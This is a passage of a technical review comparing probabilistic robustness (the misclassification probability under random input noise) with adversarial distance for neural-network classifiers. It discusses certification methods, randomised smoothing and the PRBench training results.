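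*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) uses a version of the theorem with an unspecified constant, which is enough to prove how networks behave as they grow but not to calculate a percentage for a particular network. *Probabilistic Robustness Estimates for Deep Neural Networks* (Couellan, 2020) derives concentration bounds for deep networks. According to *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, these bounds limit how far the outputs stray from their original values, but don't immediately limit the probability of misclassification. Bounding that probability also requires comparing the change in the outputs with the lead, since the label can't change while every score stays within half the lead of its original value.

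### Linear bounds on the network

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, avoid a single limit on the slope by enclosing the margin function between two linear functions. Existing verifiers already compute such functions. They replace each neuron's bent response with straight lines above and below it and combine the lines layer by layer. The result is valid for all inputs within a box around the nominal input x₀:

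s(x) ≤ w · x + b, if no input differs from x₀ by more than r.

The network can make an error only where the upper function is zero or positive. Let μ = w · x₀ + b be the function's value at the nominal input, and suppose it is negative. If the errors are independent, symmetric and never larger than r, Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on sums of bounded random variables, gives

P ≤ exp(−μ² / (2r²‖w‖²)).

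The formula could allow much larger errors than a worst-case analysis does. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, every weight is 1/28, so that ‖w‖ is 1, and μ is −1. An attacker who changes every pixel by r can raise the function by 28r, so the worst-case analysis allows changes of up to 0.036. Random errors mostly cancel, so the formula bounds P below 0.01% for r up to 0.23, which is more than six times as large.

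The measured gains were smaller. For a tolerance of 0.01%, Weng and colleagues certified noise 76% larger than the worst-case limit on an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons. The gain was 34% with four such layers and 11% on a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers. The upper function must hold throughout the box, so it gets looser as the box grows. Raising the tolerance from 0.01% to 95% on the two-layer network increased the certified noise only from 0.0556 to 0.0582.

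Weng and colleagues calculate their upper bound on P without sampling, and for bounded noise it holds with certainty. Their phrase "99.99% confidence" refers to a tolerance of 0.01%.

Weng and colleagues' treatment of Gaussian noise is less secure. The linear functions apply only inside the box, and Gaussian noise can fall outside it. They choose a standard deviation of at most r/3 so that about 99.7% of the noise stays inside, but that percentage applies to a single pixel. With 784 independent pixels at a standard deviation of r/3, the chance that all of them stay inside is 0.9973⁷⁸⁴, or 12%, so the certificate doesn't cover the other 88% of noisy images. A valid certificate would have to add the probability of leaving the box to the limit on P. To keep that probability below 0.01%, the box would have to extend 5.3 standard deviations in each direction.

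### Certificates from samples

In *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, Anderson and Sojoudi avoid linear bounds altogether. They draw N noisy inputs and find the smallest lead among them. If it isn't negative, they certify that P is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + 1).

For a tolerance of 0.1% and a δ of one in 100,000, this takes 25,026 draws, about twice as many as necessary. If the smallest lead is non-negative, no draw was misclassified. This happens with probability (1 − P)ᴺ, so 11,508 draws give the same guarantee.

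They searched for the largest uniform noise that passes the test on several MNIST networks, and compared it with the limits from PROVEN. The brightness scale runs from 0 to 1, and each figure is an average over ten images:

| Network | Proven free of errors | P of at most 0.1%, PROVEN | P of at most 0.1%, samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.027 | 0.049 | 0.350 |
| 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.032 | 0.055 | 0.607 |
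| 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.645 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.569 |

For the largest network, the sampling method certified noise 44 times as large as PROVEN did, but took about nine minutes compared with PROVEN's one. On linear classifiers, where PROVEN's linear step is exact, the sampling method certified noise about 1.6 times as large. The loose linear functions therefore account for most of the difference on deep networks.

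The table overstates how much noise leaves the label unchanged, because Anderson and Sojoudi compared the correct label with only one randomly chosen incorrect label per image. Another incorrect label could score higher than the correct one at a lower noise level. Sampling can account for all incorrect labels without extra computation by counting every draw whose label changes. PROVEN requires a separate upper bound for each incorrect label, and the sum of these bounds is an upper bound on P.

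The search also tests several noise levels, and each test could pass wrongly. With 20 tests, the chance that at least one does is at most 20 in 100,000, which is still small enough for most purposes.

The certificate becomes very conservative when the tolerance is looser. At a tolerance of 25%, misclassification rates were only 0.1% to 0.3% in a check with over 48,000 new draws. The test requires about 100 draws without an error, which would almost never happen if P were near 25%. Allowing some errors would bring the certified noise closer to the true limit. For example, 400 errors in 2,000 draws would still show that P is below 25% with 99.999% confidence.

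Mangal, Nori and Orso combine proof and sampling in *Robustness of Neural Networks*. They use importance sampling and abstract interpretation, which follows a whole set of inputs through the network and returns a set certain to contain every output. Proof can reduce the number of samples needed. If it rules out errors for 99% of the noise, and 3,000 draws from the other 1% show no error, P is at most 0.001% with 95% confidence. Plain sampling would need 300,000 draws for the same limit. However, their robustness condition concerns pairs of inputs, so it doesn't directly limit P.

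### Splitting the problem into smaller ones

Branch and bound, a technique from optimisation, can make a calculated bound as tight as desired. The version by Boetius and colleagues works on boxes of inputs:

1. Start with one box that contains the whole input space.
2. Calculate a lower and an upper limit on the margin function within each box.
3. If the upper limit is negative, count the box as safe. If the lower limit is zero or positive, count it as misclassified.
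4. Split the undecided boxes that have the highest probability, and return to step 2.

At any moment, P is at least the total probability of the boxes proved misclassified and at most 1 minus that of the boxes proved safe. In the fog example with a reading of 40 and σ = 5, suppose the program has proved that readings below 48 are safe and readings above 52 are misclassified. P is then between 0.8% and 5.5%. Narrowing the undecided interval to 49–51 narrows the range to 1.4%–3.6%. The true value is 2.3%.

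These bounds are certain except for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, which Boetius and colleagues do not account for. The program can also handle correlated Gaussian noise by starting from independent noise and treating the transformation that creates the correlations as an extra first layer of the network.

The method works best with few inputs. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. On a desktop computer without a graphics card, the method solved a robustness problem for these networks in 21 seconds on average. An earlier exact method had taken 33 minutes. In a new benchmark based on income data, with networks of up to eight inputs and 10,000 neurons, the method solved seven of the eight problems within an hour.

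As with decision trees, the obstacle is that the number of boxes multiplies with every added input. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) also says that this kind of subdivision has exponential complexity in high dimensions. Boetius and colleagues note that the general problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

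*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on neurons instead of inputs. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged, so a neuron's response is linear once the sign of its input is fixed. The program therefore takes one neuron at a time and divides the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is negative and one where it is non-negative. Once every neuron's sign is fixed, the network is linear in each case and the upper and lower limits on P coincide.

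Each problem was to determine whether Gaussian noise of small variance leaves the label correct with probability at least 95%. Each method had two minutes per problem on a powerful graphics card. The table shows the share of problems that each method settled, using the better of two variants for neuron splitting.

| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | Input splitting | Neuron splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
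| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers with 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 competition networks | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

Neuron splitting extends probabilistic verification to small image classifiers, but the experimental results so far aren't certain. Each case in the split corresponds to a region with many flat sides, and computing its exact probability is slow when the classifier has thousands of inputs. Wang and Tsiotras instead estimated these probabilities by sampling, and nearly all of their results have a confidence above 99.99%.

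Plain sampling can provide the same kind of guarantee with far less computation. If 180 noisy inputs produce no error, P is below 5% with 99.99% confidence, whatever the network's size. The verifier would have an advantage if it could compute the regions' probabilities exactly or calculate an upper bound on them.

### From a noise probability to a distance

Randomised smoothing works in the opposite direction, using a probability under noise to prove a bound on distance. Cohen and colleagues build a smoothed classifier from an existing one. For each input, it returns the label that the original classifier most often gives to copies of that input with added isotropic Gaussian noise.

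Suppose the original classifier gives label A to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above ½. An attacker now shifts the input by a change of length t. The shift reduces A's share the most if all the other labels fill a half-space in the direction of the shift, and the share is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ). This stays above ½ as long as t is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and a majority of 99%, R is 0.58, so no shorter shift can change the smoothed classifier's label. The proof holds for any original classifier. Cohen and colleagues also show that no larger radius can be guaranteed if only the labels' shares are known.

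In practice, p is estimated by sampling, so the radius holds with a stated confidence. The experiments used 100,000 noisy copies per image and 99.9% confidence, and each ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Even if every copy receives the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise it to about 4.4σ.

With σ = 0.25, the smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled 67% of the test photographs correctly, and 49% were labelled correctly and certified to a radius of 0.5. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%, and 12% of photographs were labelled correctly and certified to a radius of 3. Ordinary predictions also require sampling, and with 100 copies per photograph and σ = 0.25, the program returned no label 12% of the time.

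The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original one. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves it a distance of about 97. The original classifier could mislabel the photograph and every image within a distance of 50, and the smoothed classifier could still receive a radius of 0.58 or more, because practically all the noisy copies lie farther away than that.

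If the original classifier also assigns label A to the nominal input, its P is at most 1 minus the lower limit on p. When all 100,000 copies receive label A, this bound is 0.007%, with 99.9% confidence.

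## Whether probability and distance agree in practice, and which to use

Constructed examples show that ranking predictions by their distance to the nearest decision boundary can put them in the wrong order of risk. Finding out how often this happens with trained classifiers requires measuring both distance and misclassification probability on the same predictions or models.

### Three tests on single predictions

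Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on three small classifiers. For each test input, they estimated P by adding random noise and counting label changes, and used a search algorithm to find a nearby input with a different label. They divided the distance to that input by the largest such distance in the test set, so that 1 − P and the scaled distance both lay between 0 and 1.

The first test used the Iris flower measurements, reduced to two classes. A random forest of ten shallow trees was trained on two thirds of the flowers, and the rest were used for testing. The full dataset has 150 flowers of three species, so the test probably covered about 33. The second test used a neural network with two layers of 256 neurons and 32 measurements per radar signal from the Ionosphere dataset, which has 351 signals in total. In both tests, the noise was normal with the same covariance matrix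 for every input, and each estimate of P came from 10,000 noisy copies. Scher and Trügler repeated the sampling 20 times, and the results of any two runs correlated above 0.999.

The two scores were correlated, but they ranked some inputs differently. Scher and Trügler rightly put more weight on the ranking than on the correlation, because the correlation would be imperfect even for a flat boundary. With σ = 0.2, for example, inputs at distances of 1 and 2 both have a P below one in a million, so their values of 1 − P are practically equal.

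The correlation also depended on the size of the noise. When the noise is very small, almost every P is zero, so there is no variation for the distance to predict. When it is very large, most draws land far past the nearest boundary, and P depends mainly on how much of the surrounding space each label occupies. The distance is most informative at sizes in between. Scher and Trügler point out that the most informative size depends on the classifier, so it is unlikely to match the actual noise, which depends on the application.

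Measurement error may cause part of the disagreement. With 10,000 draws, inputs whose true P is 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ will almost always show no label changes, so the estimates can't rank them. Agreement between repeated runs doesn't rule this out, because the correlation depends mostly on inputs with a large P. The searches for the nearest boundary point are also approximate. One of them failed to converge properly on Ionosphere, so Scher and Trügler used another algorithm for that dataset. They don't report how much the rankings differ, so the two tests support the claim that the measures can disagree on trained classifiers, but not any claim about how much.

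### Fog at Graz airport

The third test is closer to a real application because the noise comes from a ten-member weather ensemble and differs from hour to hour. Scher and Trügler divided the hourly data for 2022 into four-week blocks, with two weeks for training, one for validation and one for testing. That leaves about 2,200 test hours, but they cover far fewer independent weather situations because consecutive hours resemble each other.

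For many of these hours, P was close to zero, so errors in the weather data were unlikely to change the prediction. For others it was substantial, but it never exceeded 50%.

Scher and Trügler note that this would not hold for every good classifier, since the network had no information about the uncertainty during training. But it would hold for every classifier with a flat boundary. If the noise is normal and centred on the nominal input, P is then Φ(−d/σ⊥), which is always below 50%. P can be higher only if the boundary bends around the input, as it does in the fog program with two sensors. With readings of 50.5 and 90.2%, just inside the corner of the "fog" region, P is 71%. One would expect no cases above 50% at Graz if the boundary there were nearly flat, but their absence doesn't prove that it is flat.

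The fog test also can't separate two reasons for disagreement. The distance doesn't account for the shape of the boundary, or for some hours having noisier data than others. Dividing each distance by the noise's standard deviation in that direction would have removed the second reason, but Scher and Trügler didn't compare the rankings that way. If the rankings had agreed after that scaling, the flat-boundary formula would have been good enough for this network, and an operator could have replaced thousands of draws per prediction with one search.

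### Training for stability under noise

Comparisons of whole models are much larger. The 229 models in PRBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2025 and have since revised, cover 7 image datasets, 10 network architectures and 13 training methods. Besides ordinary training and several forms of adversarial training, the benchmark includes methods designed to lower P:

- **Averaging over noise.** The program adds one random draw of noise to each training image and minimises the usual loss. Over many passes, this minimises the average loss under noise. It costs no more than ordinary training.
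- **Conditional value-at-risk.** The program draws 20 noisy copies of each image and minimises the average loss over the worst share of them. If that share is 10%, only two copies count. A related method uses entropic value-at-risk, which takes all the copies into account but gives more weight to large losses.
- **The hybrid method.** The program runs an adversarial attack from several starting points and gets up to five misclassified versions of an image. It trains on the one with the largest surrounding region in which every input is misclassified. The aim is to remove large regions of errors first, because they contribute most to P.

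The benchmark measures adversarial robustness as accuracy under attack, where the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. To measure probabilistic robustness, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the images that the network originally classified correctly, and calculate the share of noisy copies that remain correct. They use 100 copies per image. The table gives their results for one architecture, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of two sizes and the strongest attack:

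| Training method | Accuracy on exact images | Accuracy under attack | Still correct, noise up to 0.03 | Still correct, noise up to 0.12 | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 3 |
| Averaging over uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 3 |
| Conditional value-at-risk | 89.9% | 0% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 61 |
| Hybrid | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 160 |
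| Standard adversarial training | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 30 |

Adversarial training improved both measures. Averaging over noise also made predictions more stable and kept nearly all the accuracy on exact images, but the attack still succeeded on every image. Zhang and colleagues report the same broad pattern across their datasets and architectures. They conclude that adversarial training also brings stability under noise, but that training for stability under noise does not bring adversarial robustness.

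Training against attacks also protects a network from random noise, but training on noise gives little protection from attacks, because random changes mostly cancel while an attacker can make them all push the margin the same way. For a linear margin function with equal weights on the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker's total push is √(3 · 3,072) = 96 times the standard deviation of the push from uniform noise with the same limit. To withstand the attack, the margin must therefore be at least 96 standard deviations, whereas 2.33 are enough to keep P at 1%. Once the margin is a few standard deviations, random noise almost never causes an error, so training on noise does little to increase the margin further.

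The result for conditional value-at-risk also shows that measurements of distance can be unreliable when the attack is weak. That network labelled 33.5% of the images correctly under a weaker attack but none under the strongest, so the weaker attack had missed errors.

### Agreement between groups, disagreement within them

The two measures agree that adversarially trained networks are more robust than ordinary ones, but they agree much less on which form of adversarial training is best. Zhang and colleagues tested six forms and the hybrid method on the same ResNet-18. The hybrid had the lowest accuracy under attack but the greatest stability under noise, so a developer choosing by accuracy under attack would have missed the method most stable under noise. Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between accuracy under attack and stability in noise of up to 0.12 is −0.68, meaning that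 methods ranked higher on one measure tended to rank lower on the other. The differences between methods are only a few percentage points, and another training run might change the order.

Probability and distance disagree more in other architectures. After ordinary training, ViT-L, a vision transformer with 307 million parameters, correctly classified 98.5% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images. The attack found an error for every image. But under random noise of up to 0.12 per pixel value, almost four times the attacker's limit, 88% of noisy copies of correctly classified images kept the correct label.

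### Stable predictions and correct ones

The benchmark's measure of stability leaves out every image the network originally got wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that keeping a wrong answer under noise isn't meaningful robustness. They also found that the published code for the conditional value-at-risk method counted such images, and corrected this in their own tests.

The choice favours adversarial training, which gets more exact images wrong. An operator who wants correct answers in noisy conditions needs the share of all noisy images that the network labels correctly. Multiplying the accuracy on exact images by the stability figure gives a slight underestimate of this share, because it omits wrong answers that noise happens to correct. The results for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 are:

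| Training method | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.08 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Averaging over uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Averaging over Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Hybrid | 86.1% | 84.7% | 82.4% |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

At the smallest noise size, even the ordinary network is more accurate than the adversarially trained one. Averaging over Gaussian noise does best at a noise size of 0.08 and matches standard adversarial training at 0.12. The hybrid has an advantage only at the largest noise size. For ViT-L at 0.12, ordinary training gives about 86.7% accuracy and standard adversarial training gives 85.6%.

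These figures weaken Zhang and colleagues' cautious hypothesis that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at noise. The hypothesis is plausible if the network must also withstand attacks. If the network faces only moderate sensor noise, averaging over noise gives more correct answers and takes a tenth of the training time.

Zhang and colleagues also report that methods aimed at noise have a smaller gap in stability between training and test images. At a noise size of 0.03, they give the gap as 4.8 points for averaging over uniform noise and 11.4 points for standard adversarial training. The 11.4-point gap can't refer to stability as they define it, because standard adversarial training reaches 99.6% on the test images, so the gap could be at most 0.4 points. It would fit the share of all images labelled correctly under noise, which is 83.5% on the test set. If so,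 the gap mostly reflects how well the networks classify new images, not how stable their predictions are.

Testing 100 noisy copies per image is enough for averages over thousands of images, but not for checking single images against strict tolerances. If an image has a P of 2%, there is a 40% chance that at most one of its 100 copies will be misclassified, which would let it pass a test with a 1% tolerance.

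### Probabilistic adversarial training

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, September 2026) describes a method that starts from a bound on P and defines two distributions over images. The "distance" distribution, which is also the noise distribution, gives the most weight to images close to the original. The "victim" distribution gives the most weight to images on which the network does badly. Its density is proportional to exp(c · f(x)), where c is a positive constant and f(x) is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label. Adversarial examples are likely where both densities are high, so the method trains the network to push the two distributions apart.

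The bound is

P ≤ (log Z − H − KL) / γ.

Z is the constant that makes the victim density integrate to one. H is the entropy of the noise distribution, which measures its spread. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the noise distribution is from the victim distribution. The divisor γ is c times the smallest loss of any misclassified input.

The expression is simpler than it looks. Writing out the divergence shows that the numerator equals c times the average loss under noise. The constant c cancels, which leaves

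P ≤ average loss under noise / smallest loss of a misclassified input.

The misclassified inputs make up a share P of the noise, and each has at least the smallest loss among them, so the average loss is at least P times that smallest loss.

The bound assumes that the noise distribution is correct and produces only valid images, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. It also assumes that γ is positive, which is always true with cross-entropy loss. When an input is misclassified, another label is at least as probable as the true one, so the true label has a probability of at most 50% and the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir treat γ as a fixed scaling factor during training, although it changes with the network. Replacing the smallest loss with ln 2 would remove this dependence on the network.

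The bound is weak as a certificate. If a network assigns 99% probability to the true label on every noisy copy, its P is zero, but its average loss is 0.01, so the bound is 1.5%. Proving that P is at most 10⁻⁶ this way would require an average loss below 7 × 10⁻⁷.

The numerator is the average loss, so improving the bound means minimising the average loss under noise. The simplest method in PRBench, averaging over noise, aims to do this. The practical algorithm departs from it to resemble adversarial training. It uses Langevin sampling to generate one adversarial example per image, with steps that tend towards a higher loss and a shorter distance. It then weights each example by exp(−βf), so examples with a high loss count for less. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove that, for large batches and exact sampling, this algorithm optimises an objective that still bounds P, though less tightly.

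The method was more stable under noise than several forms of adversarial training on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with each of two architectures. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 80.6% of its predictions stayed the same under the largest noise, compared with 77.0% for standard adversarial training, but its accuracy under a standard attack was only 32.5%, compared with 45.8%. The two measures disagree in the same way among the adversarial methods in PRBench.

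It is less clear that the weights cause the improvement. With β = 0.001, the value Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir suggest, an example with a loss of 5 receives a weight only 0.5% lower than one with no loss. Yet removing the weights reduced stability from 67.1% to 64.0% in one setting on CIFAR-100, and made practically no difference in another. Variation between training runs could explain these results, but only repeated runs would show whether it does. The comparison also omits averaging over noise, the method that the bound most directly supports.

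### The case for measuring probability

The choice between the measures depends on what could go wrong in use. The argument for the misclassification probability has three premises:

1. The changes to the input arise by chance.
2. Their distribution is known well enough to calculate with.
3. A small rate of failure is tolerable.

If all three premises hold, P directly measures what the operator wants to know, and the nearest-boundary distance at best approximates it. Webb and colleagues similarly object that the smallest label-changing alteration gives little information about how common such alterations are. However, each premise can fail, and the consequences differ.

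### An opponent who looks for the improbable error

The ordinary ViT-L network keeps its label for 99.3% of noisy copies with changes of up to 0.03, but an attacker with the same limit succeeds on every image, because the attacker chooses the changes instead of drawing them at random.

The usual reply is that deliberate deception is a different threat and needs a different test. That is reasonable for a fog sensor on a mast, where nobody is trying to deceive the program, but not for a spam filter or an identity check. Webb and colleagues make their case only for many applications, perhaps most, which leaves room for such exceptions.

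The probability is still useful against opponents with limited abilities, such as someone who can't edit a photograph but can retake it as often as they like, with new random noise each time. If a forged document passes an identity check with a probability of 1% per photograph, the chance that it passes at least once in 100 attempts is 63%. Limiting the number of attempts or lowering P reduces this risk, but the distance to the nearest boundary doesn't help calculate how many attempts to allow or how low P must be.

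### A noise distribution that may be wrong

As with the fog rule, a small P is very sensitive to mistakes in the assumed noise. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence of the effect on trained networks. They tested the same models under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise with a nominal size of 0.12:

| Training method | Still correct, uniform noise | Still correct, Gaussian noise | Still correct, Laplace noise |
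|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 30.6% | 29.8% |
| Averaging over uniform noise | 70.5% | 49.3% | 48.1% |
| Averaging over Gaussian noise | 85.3% | 70.5% | 69.4% |
| Standard adversarial training | 94.9% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

A network trained on uniform noise would lose 21 points of stability if the noise turned out to be Gaussian, compared with about three for the adversarially trained network. Some of this difference may come from the size of the errors rather than the shape of their distribution, since a nominal size of 0.12 need not mean the same standard deviation for each distribution. But a developer could misjudge the size too. When the noise is poorly understood, adversarial training offers some protection even if nobody intends to attack the system.

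Measuring distance still requires assumptions about the noise, because the developer has to choose a maximum error and a way of measuring the size of a change. Knowing that no change of up to 0.03 per pixel value alters the label is useful only if real errors stay within 0.03. A limit requires less knowledge than a full distribution, and it is the better choice when an engineer can guarantee a maximum error but doesn't know how often errors of each size occur. For noise without a firm maximum, such as Gaussian noise, the highest P over a range of plausible distributions is more informative than a distance.

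### A small rate applied to many inputs

Even with a failure probability of one in a million, a system that classifies a billion inputs will fail about 1,000 times. Few people would tolerate that rate if each failure could kill someone.

This objection applies to a badly chosen tolerance, not to measuring the probability. The tolerance should depend on how many inputs there are and how many failures the operator can accept. For one failure per billion inputs on average, P has to be 10⁻⁹. Confirming that by plain sampling would take about 3 billion draws without a failure, and knowing the noise accurately enough to justify the figure is even harder.

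A proof of adversarial robustness can be better than a small known failure rate when the input errors have a guaranteed maximum size. If a verifier proves that no error within that size changes the label, noise will cause no failures in any number of inputs. Such a proof is realistic for small networks with few input variables, such as those for aircraft collision avoidance. It is rarely possible for large image classifiers, so their failure rate is usually unknown unless it is estimated as a probability.

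Taking several readings also reduces random failures. If each reading has a 1% chance of a changed label and the errors are independent, a majority vote over three readings is wrong only 0.03% of the time. Errors with a common cause, such as a dirty lens, reduce this benefit, and an attacker who controls all three readings removes it.

As with any average, a few very unstable inputs could account for all 1,000 failures, for example 2,000 inputs with a P of 50% each. Testing ten noisy copies of each input would reveal 99.9% of these unstable inputs, but would require classifying ten times as many inputs. Scher and Trügler suggest that an insurer could send its less robust predictions to a human for a second assessment. If every input had a P of one in a million, this check would find almost nothing, and the operator would have to reduce the noise, repeat the measurements or improve the classifier.
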